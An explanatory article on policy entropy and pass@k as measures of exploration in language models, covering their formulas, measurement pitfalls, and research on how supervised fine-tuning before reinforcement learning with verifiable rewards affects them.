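# Policy entropy and pass@k as measures of exploration in language models, and how supervised fine-tuning changes them before reinforcement learning

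## Why reinforcement learning depends on what a model already tries

Policy entropy and pass@k are two measures of how much a language model varies its attempts at a problem. Researchers use them mainly before and during reinforcement learning, a training stage in which the model generates attempts, a program checks each one, and an algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. If no attempt succeeds, the algorithm has nothing to make more likely, so the range of answers a model gives at the start of this stage limits what the stage can achieve. Most developers first use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples and changes that range. Research on the subject mostly uses mathematics, code and puzzles because a program can check the answers.

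### How a model produces an attempt

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary that could come next. To generate an answer, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Researchers call a language model a policy because they treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

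A language model samples each token, so the same prompt can produce different attempts. Most of these choices hardly matter, such as which synonym to use, but a few determine which approach the solution takes. The probability of a whole attempt is the product of its token probabilities, so an approach that needs several unlikely steps is very rare. Suppose a geometry problem has one workable solution, which depends on four unusual steps, and the model takes each step one time in ten once it gets there. It will find the solution about once in 10,000 attempts. If training raised each probability to 56%, the model would find it about once in ten.

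Whoever runs the model can also change how tokens are drawn, without changing the model, by setting the sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each draw. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favor tokens that were already likely, and at zero the software always takes the most likely token, so repeated attempts are essentially identical. Higher temperatures give unlikely tokens more of a chance, including wrong ones. The developer DeepSeek used a temperature of 0.6 for the accuracy figures in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the reasoning model of that name, after finding that always taking the most likely token made long answers more repetitive and the scores less stable.

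### The two training stages

A reasoning model starts as a base model, which has learned to predict text in a long first phase of training. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) write that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They add that in industry, separate teams often run the two stages, each optimizing its own metrics.

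In SFT, the model learns to imitate example responses. For reasoning, these are traces, or step-by-step written solutions, usually written by a stronger model called the teacher. Training lowers the negative log-probability of the trace (*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, 2026), which in practice means raising the probability of each token given the tokens before it. DeepSeek built a dataset of about 600,000 reasoning examples by sampling several responses to each prompt from a partly trained model and keeping only the correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples on other subjects and used the whole set to fine-tune much smaller Qwen and Llama models.

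During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and start RLVR from one of them.

In RLVR, the model learns from its own complete attempts, called rollouts, instead of from the traces. An automatic check scores each rollout, for instance by comparing the final number with a reference answer or by running the code against test cases. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this stage. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It makes rollouts that score above the average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If all the rollouts in a group score the same, the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

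So SFT learns from traces that come from outside the model, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own outputs. If a trace contains a step that the model would almost never have taken, SFT will still raise the probability of that step. Reinforcement learning can't do so until the model happens to take it. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside traces also have a drawback. A teacher may often continue a solution in a way that the student hardly ever would, and SFT then trains the student on passages that reinforcement learning will rarely revisit.

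### Why a success has to turn up first

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 10, and training samples eight rollouts each time it comes to that problem. A group of eight then contains at least one success 57% of the time ($1 - 0.9^8$), so the algorithm soon has a success to reinforce. Reinforcing it raises the success rate, and later groups contain more successes.

The model solves the second problem in 1 attempt out of 10,000, so only about one group in 1,250 (0.08%) contains a success. A run that returns to this problem ten times has less than a 1% chance of sampling a correct attempt. In one sense the model can solve the problem, since its policy gives a correct solution some probability, but training will almost certainly finish without reinforcing that solution.

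*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning runs, describes a failure of this kind. The developers picked a task far beyond the base model's ability, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. Every rollout in every group failed the check, so the algorithm had no differences in reward within a group to learn from, and the model learned nothing before the run used up its computing budget.

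A different algorithm does not necessarily help. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MaxRL, a method that puts extra weight on hard prompts. As training proceeds, MaxRL keeps the success rate above zero on a larger share of prompts, but a prompt with no correct rollout still contributes no gradient (no direction in which to adjust the model). The same is true of the common methods GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO.

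Reinforcement learning cannot directly reinforce an answer that a model does not yet produce, but reinforcing the model's successes on related problems can lead it to produce that answer later. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tried several published remedies, including denser rewards and incentives for diversity, on a graph search puzzle that their base model never solved. None of them worked. When they added easier puzzles to the training set without changing the algorithm, the model eventually solved the hard ones.

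It is unclear how widely this applies. *POPE* (2026), a study of training on hard problems, also mixed easy problems with hard ones, but the strategies the model learned on the easy problems did not guide its learning on the hard ones. Perhaps easier graph puzzles resemble hard graph puzzles more closely than one reasoning problem resembles another.

Exploration here means sampling attempts that differ enough from one another to include successes that training can reinforce. Some reinforcement learning systems have a separate mechanism for trying unfamiliar actions, but a language model trained with plain GRPO relies only on the randomness of its own sampling.

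More randomness does not necessarily mean more exploration in this sense, because GRPO learns no more from several different wrong answers than from copies of the same one. *POPE* trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on problems it mostly could not solve, using methods that encourage token-level variety. The share of problems with no correct solution in eight rollouts stayed close to the share under ordinary reinforcement learning.

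### Equal accuracy, unequal variety

Policy entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over text it generates. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over problems. With k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. Researchers also report pass@k for larger k, such as pass@16 in *ExTra* (2026), because more samples can include correct attempts that a single sample misses.

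Two checkpoints with the same accuracy can differ in how much they give reinforcement learning to work with. Suppose each attempts 100 problems. The first always gives the same answer to a given problem and is right on 50 of them. The second varies its attempts and gets every problem right half of the time. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but pass@8 is 50% for the first and 99.6% for the second. Only the second gives GRPO both successes and failures on the same prompt to compare. The contrast between real checkpoints is much milder, and researchers disagree about whether it still matters after reinforcement learning.

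Zhang, Wu and Li (2026), in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, found that fine-tuning on more varied traces improved a model's generalization after reinforcement learning. They selected two equal-sized sets of traces from one pool, one with varied sequences of reasoning steps and the other with similar ones. They fine-tuned a model on each set, then gave both models the same reinforcement learning. On families of puzzles that neither model had seen in SFT, the model trained on varied traces finished 16.9 percentage points ahead on pass@8. That figure comes from a single training run for each set, although the difference was in the same direction for other models and for mathematics.

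In *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome*, Shen (2026) prepared a model for geometry problems with diagrams, using either SFT or on-policy distillation, which trains the model on its own outputs to match a teacher's token probabilities. The distilled model began reinforcement learning with roughly five to eight times the policy entropy of the SFT model, and its pass@16 was 2.0 to 5.2 points higher. After reinforcement learning, the pass@16 scores were within 1.1 points of one another, too close to tell apart. The study was small, with one task and no repeated training runs, so it could have missed a modest lasting benefit, though probably not one as large as in the puzzle experiment.

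Zhang, Wu and Li varied the content of the traces, while Shen varied the training method, which also changed the set of problems the model trained on. Both results can be correct if some kinds of variety help reinforcement learning and others do not.

### What developers advised in 2025

In 2025, DeepSeek and Meta published advice about supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that seems to conflict. Kang and colleagues cite the two as an example of contradictory views in influential work. In their summary, DeepSeek holds that initial SFT is necessary for reinforcement learning, while Meta holds that too much SFT may constrain it.

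The first half of that summary is stronger than DeepSeek's own account. The *DeepSeek-R1* report describes two models. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The base model was already right in about one attempt out of six, so successes were not scarce. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek began training the second model, R1, with SFT on thousands of long traces, which it called cold-start data. It said this was partly to avoid an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning. The report calls both SFT and reinforcement learning indispensable to the full pipeline, but it describes SFT as crucial for tasks such as creative writing, where a reliable reward is hard to define.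 In mathematics, R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on the AIME and the MATH-500 test, but about nine points lower on problems from China's national high-school olympiad. R1 also went through two rounds of SFT and two of reinforcement learning, so comparing the finished models cannot isolate the effect of the first few thousand traces.

*The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of its Llama 4 models, warns that SFT "can over-constrain the model", restricting exploration during reinforcement learning and lowering accuracy, particularly in reasoning, code and mathematics. It says the same of direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Meta therefore used other Llama models to judge the SFT examples, discarded more than half of the data as too easy, and ran only a light SFT on the rest. For Behemoth, the largest model of the series, it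 discarded 95%. Meta published no experiment comparing the old recipe with the new one. Because the change made the dataset both smaller and harder, outsiders cannot tell which of the two helped, or whether exploration was the reason.

The two recipes are more alike in practice than summaries of them suggest. DeepSeek's cold start used only thousands of traces, compared with 800,000 examples in its later SFT round, and Meta also kept a light SFT stage. Neither company reported how much SFT is too much. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey, still treats the extent of SFT as a central question. It cites several studies in which stopping SFT early lowered the accuracy of models that got no reinforcement learning afterwards. A team that judges its checkpoint by accuracy alone therefore has a good reason to keep training, even if the team that takes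 over the model would have preferred an earlier checkpoint.

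## What policy entropy measures

Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome of a random draw is. A language model's policy entropy is the entropy computed at each position in a text, averaged over all positions.

### From one token to a whole policy

For a prompt $q$ and the tokens written so far, $o_{<t}$, the token-level entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid q, o_{<t})\,\log \pi(v \mid q, o_{<t})$$

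where $\pi$ is the model's probability for a next token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the first contributes $-0.9 \ln 0.9 = 0.095$ and the second $-0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.230$, so the entropy is 0.325 nats. An even split between two tokens gives 0.693 nats, and 100,000 equally likely tokens would give 11.5. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that entropy is a property of the position, not of the token sampled there, so in the first example it is 0.325 whichever token is drawn.

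To get from positions to a policy, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sample a group of $G$ rollouts for each prompt, add up the token entropies and divide by the total number of tokens in the group, $L$. They then average over prompts:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} H_{i,t}\right]$$

Other researchers weight the tokens differently. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) averages within each response first and then over responses, so a short response counts as much as a long one. This average and the average over all pooled tokens are both called policy entropy, but they can differ. If a 100-token response averages 0.5 nats and a 900-token response averages 0.1, pooling the tokens gives 0.14 nats and averaging the two responses gives 0.30.

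A model has too many possible responses to sum over, so all reported entropy values are estimates from samples. Hao and colleagues estimate entropy on the training prompts and find that the estimate generalizes well to test sets. At each position, one can either compute the full sum over the vocabulary or record the negative log-probability of the sampled token. The two are equal in expectation (*No Free Lunch*, 2025), but the second method is noisier, though it needs only one probability per token. In the two-token example, it gives 0.105 nine times out of ten and 2.303 the tenth time, which averages to 0.325.

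Policy entropy is averaged per token, so it doesn't account for response length. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes it from sequence entropy, the uncertainty over complete responses, which adds up over the tokens instead of averaging. The two can move in opposite directions. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured a small reasoning model before and after a long reinforcement learning run called ProRL. The model's token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while its average response shrank from 10,422 tokens to 6,479. Multiplying the averages gives a rough estimate of 4,600 nats per response before the run and 3,400 after, which suggests that the model became less certain of each token but more predictable over the whole response.

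### Why reported values are hard to compare

Sampling temperature changes entropy without changing the model. The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1 (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). At a temperature of 2, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 become their square roots, 0.949 and 0.316, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. The entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.562 nats. At 0.6, the temperature DeepSeek used for its accuracy figures, the original probabilities become about 0.975 and 0.025, and the entropy falls to 0.117 nats.

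Papers differ in where they apply the temperature. Wang, Yu and colleagues include it in their entropy formula. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) samples text at a chosen temperature but computes entropy from the unscaled probabilities that the inference software returns. The temperature still affects this second measurement because it influences which text the model writes, and therefore which positions are averaged.

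A training method can look more exploratory because it samples at a higher temperature. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) checks for this in a method called PTGS, which can assign temperatures of up to 1.5 during training. The paper measures entropy at each run's own sampling temperature, so comparing PTGS with an ordinary run at 1.0 was not fair. It therefore added ordinary runs that sampled every rollout at 1.3 or 1.5. On FrozenLake, a grid navigation puzzle, the ordinary run at 1.5 reached about the same entropy as PTGS but had lower coverage.

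The choice of prompts matters about as much. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy of DAPO-32B, a model trained with a variant of GRPO, as 0.19 on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, and 0.44 on Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions. Averaged over five benchmarks, the model's entropy was 0.18 before reinforcement learning and 0.29 after, a smaller difference than the one between AMC 2023 and Minerva.

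The third thing to match is the source of the text used to measure entropy. Policy entropy uses the model's own responses. During SFT, the same formula is easy to apply to a teacher's traces because they are already available, but they can contain passages the model might never write. The result measures how unsure the model is while following the teacher's solution.

The SFT loss on those traces also differs from entropy. Suppose the teacher wrote the token to which the model gives probability 0.1. The loss at that position is 2.303, but the entropy is still 0.325 because the model puts most of its probability on another token. A high loss therefore does not imply that the model's outputs are varied.

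Measuring several checkpoints on one fixed text is useful because it compares them at identical positions. Wang, Yu and colleagues took responses from a model that had finished reinforcement learning and found the 20% of positions where its entropy was highest. About 87% of those positions were also in the base model's highest-entropy 20%. This overlap shows that the two models are uncertain at similar points in the same text, but it doesn't measure how varied each model's own responses would be.

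Studies of SFT differ on most of these settings. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) measures entropy on 40 programming problems at temperature 1.0, while Shen measures it on the model's rollouts for geometry problems with diagrams. A value of 0.2 nats in one study is therefore not directly comparable to 0.2 nats in the other. Ratios between checkpoints within a single study, such as the five- to eightfold gap Shen found, are safer to use.

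### What the average hides

In a 100-token response, a model that is certain of 95 tokens and has an entropy of 1 nat at each of the other five has a mean entropy of 0.05 nats. A model with an entropy of 0.05 nats at every token has the same mean.

The two models would behave differently. A choice among three options with probabilities of 54%, 27% and 19% has an entropy of about one nat. If the first model faces five such choices, its most common response would appear about 5% of the time. The second model could give its top choice a probability of 99.1% at every token, in which case about 40% of its responses would be identical and the rest would differ from them at a few scattered points. If the five choices determine how to attack the problem, only the first model is trying different approaches to any useful extent.

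Entropy varies widely between the tokens of real responses. Wang, Yu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, answer problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and recorded the entropy of more than a million tokens at a temperature of 1.0. Just over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats. Only 20% were above 0.672 nats, which is roughly the entropy of an even choice between two tokens.

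With a distribution that lopsided, the mean can fall while the most uncertain positions become more common. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes this happening in a model that reasons about images. Between steps 140 and 220 of reinforcement learning, average entropy declined steadily, but tokens with an entropy above 6.8 became more frequent. The report suggests that this may reflect more exploration or harder examples. If the unit is nats, 6.8 corresponds to about 900 equally likely next tokens, which seems unlikely to be a choice between ways of solving a problem.

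### Uncertain tokens at decision points

Wang, Yu and colleagues ranked the tokens in their sample by average entropy, leaving out any that appeared 100 times or fewer. Words that connect or redirect an argument, such as "wait", "however", "because" and "suppose", ranked near the top, which means the model was especially uncertain when it chose them. Word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions ranked near the bottom. The researchers called the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because a different choice there can change the course of the solution.

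They tested the idea by giving forking tokens (those with entropy above 0.672 nats) one temperature and all other tokens another. Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could make the output nonsensical. This is better evidence than the word list because they changed the uncertainty and observed the effect.

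In a training experiment that pointed the same way, reinforcement learning updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 70.7%, compared with 66.6% when training used every token. The gain was 3.0 points for a 14-billion-parameter model and 0.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one. Training on the other 80% alone made performance much worse. The experiment shows that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from updates at uncertain positions, but not that a model with more uncertainty overall would learn better.

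Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Exploration*, found related patterns in the Qwen2.5 base model. Logical connectives had higher average entropy than other tokens, as did sentences containing words such as "verify" or "check". They also used embeddings to compare each sentence written during reinforcement learning with the five most similar sentences from the base model, and labeled the most distant 10% as rare. These rare sentences also had higher entropy. All three results are correlations. *HTPO* (2026) reports the forking-token pattern on a different set of mathematics prompts, but it again uses Qwen3-8B, so it adds little about other model families.

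Other work disputes how well high entropy identifies decisions. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) looked at the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy and found mostly "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. Words such as "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively" were common among the 1% of tokens the model had given the lowest probability. The disagreement may be partly due to method, since the words with the highest average entropy need not be the ones found at the individual positions with the highest entropy.

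In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) first identified planning phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", and then measured the entropy of their tokens. To find the phrases automatically, they took all sequences of three to five tokens from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. More than half of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of those high-entropy tokens were planning tokens.

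These figures are compatible because planning tokens are rare. For example, a 1,000-token response might have 300 high-entropy tokens and 40 planning tokens, with 25 tokens in both groups. Then 63% of the planning tokens would have high entropy, but only 8% of the high-entropy tokens would involve planning. The true share of high-entropy tokens that involve planning is probably somewhat higher than the measured one, because the phrase list was not meant to be complete and a single word such as "suppose" can also set a direction. Even so, an entropy average seems to reflect mostly uncertainty about phrasing and calculation.

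### Variety of wording, method and answer

Suppose a model solves the same quadratic equation ten times. The responses are all worded differently. Six factor the expression and four apply the quadratic formula, and nine reach the right answer and one makes a mistake. The entropy of these ten responses depends on how we group them. It is 2.303 nats if we group them by exact text, 0.673 nats by method, and 0.325 nats by final answer.

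Yu and colleagues show that the entropy over complete correct responses equals the entropy over solution strategies plus the average entropy within each strategy, which measures variety in wording and detail. The example also includes the one wrong attempt, which their formula would exclude. Of its 2.303 nats, 0.673 come from the choice of method and 1.630 from different ways of writing up the same method. A model could lose all 1.630 nats and still try each method as often as before.

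Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of responses with the same meaning. Yu and colleagues credit the idea to work from 2023 and 2024 by Kuhn, Gal, Farquhar and others. They themselves group correct solutions by core strategy, using a model as judge and people to audit the grouping. They then convert the entropy $H$ into an effective number of strategies, $e^{H}$, which is 1.96 for the six-to-four split above.

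Researchers also use the term "entropy" for other quantities. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) computes semantic entropy for each training question and uses it to order the questions by difficulty. Wang, Xu and colleagues count how often each planning phrase appears across the model's responses and compute the entropy of those frequencies. A rise in this entropy could mean that the model tries more methods on each problem, or that each response has become longer and contains more kinds of planning, even if all attempts at a given problem use the same method.

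Answer diversity is simpler to measure because it needs no judgment about meaning. Wu and colleagues sample 32 responses to a question, extract the final answers and compute

$$H_{\text{answer}} = -\sum_{j} f_j \ln f_j$$

where $f_j$ is the share of responses that give answer $j$. Unfinished responses count as one more answer. The value is zero if all 32 agree and 3.47 nats if all of them differ.

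Token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions. The ProRL run raised token entropy from 0.44 to 0.52 but lowered answer entropy from 1.30 to 0.66, while accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. DAPO-32B showed the same combination. The two measures can also rank models differently, even when the models were trained from the same checkpoint. Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B (0.16 against 0.23) but higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50).

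When a problem has one correct answer, developers want low answer diversity, provided the responses agree on that answer. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) grouped 256 responses per question by final answer and found less diversity after reinforcement learning at every level of difficulty, including on questions the base model almost never solved. On the harder questions, the responses often concentrated on a wrong answer. If every response is correct, answer entropy is zero regardless of how many methods the model can use to solve the problem.

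### Token entropy and semantic entropy in MiMO-VL-7B

Wang, Xu and colleagues tracked several of these measures while training MiMO-VL-7B, a Xiaomi model that reasons about text and images. They compared GRPO with their own variant, HICRA, which gives planning tokens 20% more credit than other tokens when an attempt scores above its group's average, and a 20% smaller penalty when it scores below.

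Token entropy collapsed under both methods. The researchers attribute this to the many tokens that carry out routine steps, which the model soon becomes certain of, lowering the average. Semantic entropy, which they use to mean the variety among planning phrases, stayed high throughout and was consistently higher with HICRA. Pass@8 on the training problems rose quickly and then leveled off at about the same value for both methods, so it was no longer useful for comparing them. HICRA still finished with higher accuracy on all four test sets, by margins from 2.2 points on EMMA to 7.0 on MathVista.

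The model was still using a wide range of planning phrases and improving in accuracy when token entropy alone would have suggested that exploration had stopped. This is a useful counterexample, but weaker evidence that semantic entropy predicts accuracy. HICRA acts directly on the planning tokens from which the researchers compute semantic entropy, so it could have raised both semantic entropy and accuracy without one causing the other. Pass@8 saturated on those training problems, which might not happen with harder problems or a different number of attempts.

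### Why high entropy can be noise

A problem usually has a few correct solutions and an enormous number of incorrect ones. If training spreads a model's probability more widely without regard to correctness, most of the added variety is likely to be mistakes. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin et al., 2026) makes this argument against both token and sequence entropy, since neither formula has a term for whether an attempt succeeds.

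Measurements by Yu and colleagues fit the argument. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with each of six reinforcement learning algorithms, and in all 12 trained models, failed attempts had higher average token entropy than successful ones. Harder questions could have caused this by producing both more failures and more uncertainty, so the researchers repeated the comparison within questions that had at least eight failed and eight successful attempts. The difference remained in all 12 models and was statistically significant in 10.

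Policy entropy depends partly on accuracy. Suppose successful attempts average 0.2 nats per token and failed ones 0.4. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a policy entropy of 0.34. If its success rate rises to 70% and nothing else changes, its entropy drops to 0.26, although its correct solutions are as varied as before. A checkpoint may therefore have high entropy mainly because it fails often.

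However, models can also be confidently wrong. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) sampled 64 new continuations from each selected point in finished responses. When the point was in a low-entropy stretch of an incorrect response, the continuations tended to be incorrect too. Some added uncertainty might have helped in those cases.

Rewarding entropy at every token seems to work poorly. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B by adding an entropy reward to GRPO. Token entropy rose and responses grew longer, but validation accuracy stagnated. The model scored 57.4% on MATH-500, against 77.6% with plain GRPO, though it did a few points better on AMC 2023. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) cites earlier findings that even focusing only on high-entropy tokens often leads to scattered, undirected exploration.

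But very low entropy may still be a warning sign. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, ranking the algorithms by entropy did not give the same order as ranking them by accuracy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 71.0% on MATH-500 with the larger model, up from 36.0% before training. At both model sizes, however, it had the lowest pass@64 and kept the smallest share of the original solution strategies. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between algorithms are unreliable, but GTPO's pass@64 was 5.6 points below the next-lowest with the smaller model and 3.0 points below with the larger.

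Fu and colleagues propose to measure only the useful part of the variety. Their effective entropy uses the formula for sequence entropy but sets the contribution of every incorrect attempt to zero:

$$H_{\text{eff}} = -\sum_{o} r(o)\,\pi(o \mid q)\,\log \pi(o \mid q)$$

where $r(o)$ is 1 if the complete response $o$ is correct and 0 if it is not. This removes the noise from wrong answers, but the result still mixes variety with accuracy. Suppose the negative log-probability of a correct response averages 300 nats. A model that succeeds 10% of the time then has an effective entropy of 30, and one that succeeds 50% of the time has 150, even if both know exactly the same solutions. Longer correct responses raise the number as well. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that variety of strategy needs a separate test. When they trained models to increase effective entropy, they also counted distinct strategies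 on MATH-500 problems, using equal numbers of correct responses from each model, and found more of them than after plain GRPO.

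## What pass@k measures

Effective entropy counts variety only when it leads to a correct answer. Pass@k does something similar but is simpler. To compute it, we sample k attempts at a problem, check each one, and record whether any is correct. The wording and method of the attempts don't affect the score.

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took the metric from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and applied it to HumanEval, their set of 164 hand-written Python problems. They ran each generated program against unit tests, which check its output for particular inputs. Researchers had often scored programs by how closely their text matched a reference solution, although two programs can look different and do the same job. Chen and colleagues' model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with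 one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

If a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, then over $T$ problems

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Averaged over these three problems, pass@1 is 36%. With 100 attempts, the model is almost certain to solve the first two and has a 39% chance of solving the third, so pass@100 is 80%.

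### Estimating pass@k from a sample

Nobody knows the true success rates, so researchers have to estimate pass@k. They could draw exactly k attempts per problem and count the problems with a success, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues draw a larger number of attempts, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and compute for each problem

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

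The fraction is the share of all sets of $k$ attempts, chosen from the $n$, that contain no correct attempt. Suppose a model gets 2 of 16 attempts right and we want pass@4. There are 1,820 ways to choose 4 attempts from the 16, and 1,001 of them contain neither correct attempt, so the estimate is $1 - 1001/1820 = 0.450$.

Plugging the observed success rate into the first formula gives $1-(1-2/16)^4 = 0.414$, but this method underestimates pass@k on average. The curve $1-(1-p)^k$ flattens as $p$ grows, so underestimating the success rate lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. For example, when $n = k = 10$ and one attempt succeeds, the unbiased estimate of pass@10 is 1, because the ten attempts contain a success, but the first formula gives 0.65.

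Even the unbiased estimate is noisy when the number of attempts, $n$, is close to $k$. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training with hints, therefore draws at least $2k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, its true pass@128 on that problem is 0.72. With 128 attempts, the estimate can only be 0 or 1, and its standard deviation is 0.45. With 256 attempts, the standard deviation falls to 0.26.

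### How two models can swap ranks

Suppose one model solves every problem with probability 0.3, and another solves half of the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher pass@1, 0.45 to 0.30, but the first has the higher pass@8, 0.94 to 0.50. The second model gains little from extra attempts because it already solves half of the problems nearly every time and can't solve the others.

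With one attempt, the score is the average success rate across problems. As k grows, the score depends more and more on how many problems have a success rate above zero, however low.

Wu and colleagues found such a swap when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset in two ways. With one attempt at each Minerva science question, the model trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 40.8% and the model trained with SFT scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO model scored 55.1% and the SFT model scored 66.9%. The original model scored 63.2% with 256 attempts, so on this measure SFT had widened the model's range and reinforcement learning had narrowed it.

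### The case that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve

Yue, Chen and colleagues (April 2025) made this kind of swap the center of a debate in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by RLVR, using large-k scores to measure which problems a model can solve at all. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled up to 128 attempts per problem on large test sets such as MATH-500 and up to 1,024 on small ones such as AIME 2024.

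The trained models scored higher at k = 1 on every benchmark, but the base models overtook them as k increased, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The same pattern held for code and for problems with images.

Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, testing it on 821 olympiad-level problems that it had not trained on:

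| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss in pass@256 came later. The loss also depends on the algorithm, since three of the five others tested finished level with the base model or slightly above it on pass@256.

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RLVR-trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. From this and similar comparisons, Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce but does not teach it new ones. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's traces had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k.

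They went further and argued that all the reasoning the trained model used was already present in the base model. Part of their evidence was that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's responses, but they checked this on only two AIME problems. Wu and colleagues also point out that a language model gives every possible finite text some probability, so the claim means little without a practical limit on how unlikely a response can be and still count as present.

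### Guessed answers and faulty reasoning

Pass@k for mathematics usually checks only the final answer, and a model with enough attempts can get that right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly would have a 0.1% chance of being right on one attempt, but a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give an example from a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their starting model, reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts. They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts, and show that pass@k is a weighted average of it:

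$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

Pass@k depends more on rare successes as k grows. At k = 128, half of the total weight falls on values of τ below 0.54%. At k = 1, all values of τ have equal weight, so the integral is ordinary accuracy.

On the harder versions of five kinds of mathematics problem, the starting model solved 14.9% of problems at least a fifth of the time (Cover@0.2), but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. After GRPO, these figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0%, even though the starting model had the higher pass@k on the probability problems at very large k. However, a reliability threshold does not separate guesses from sound solutions that the model rarely finds. Cover@0.2 excludes both, although reinforcement learning needs the rare sound solutions.

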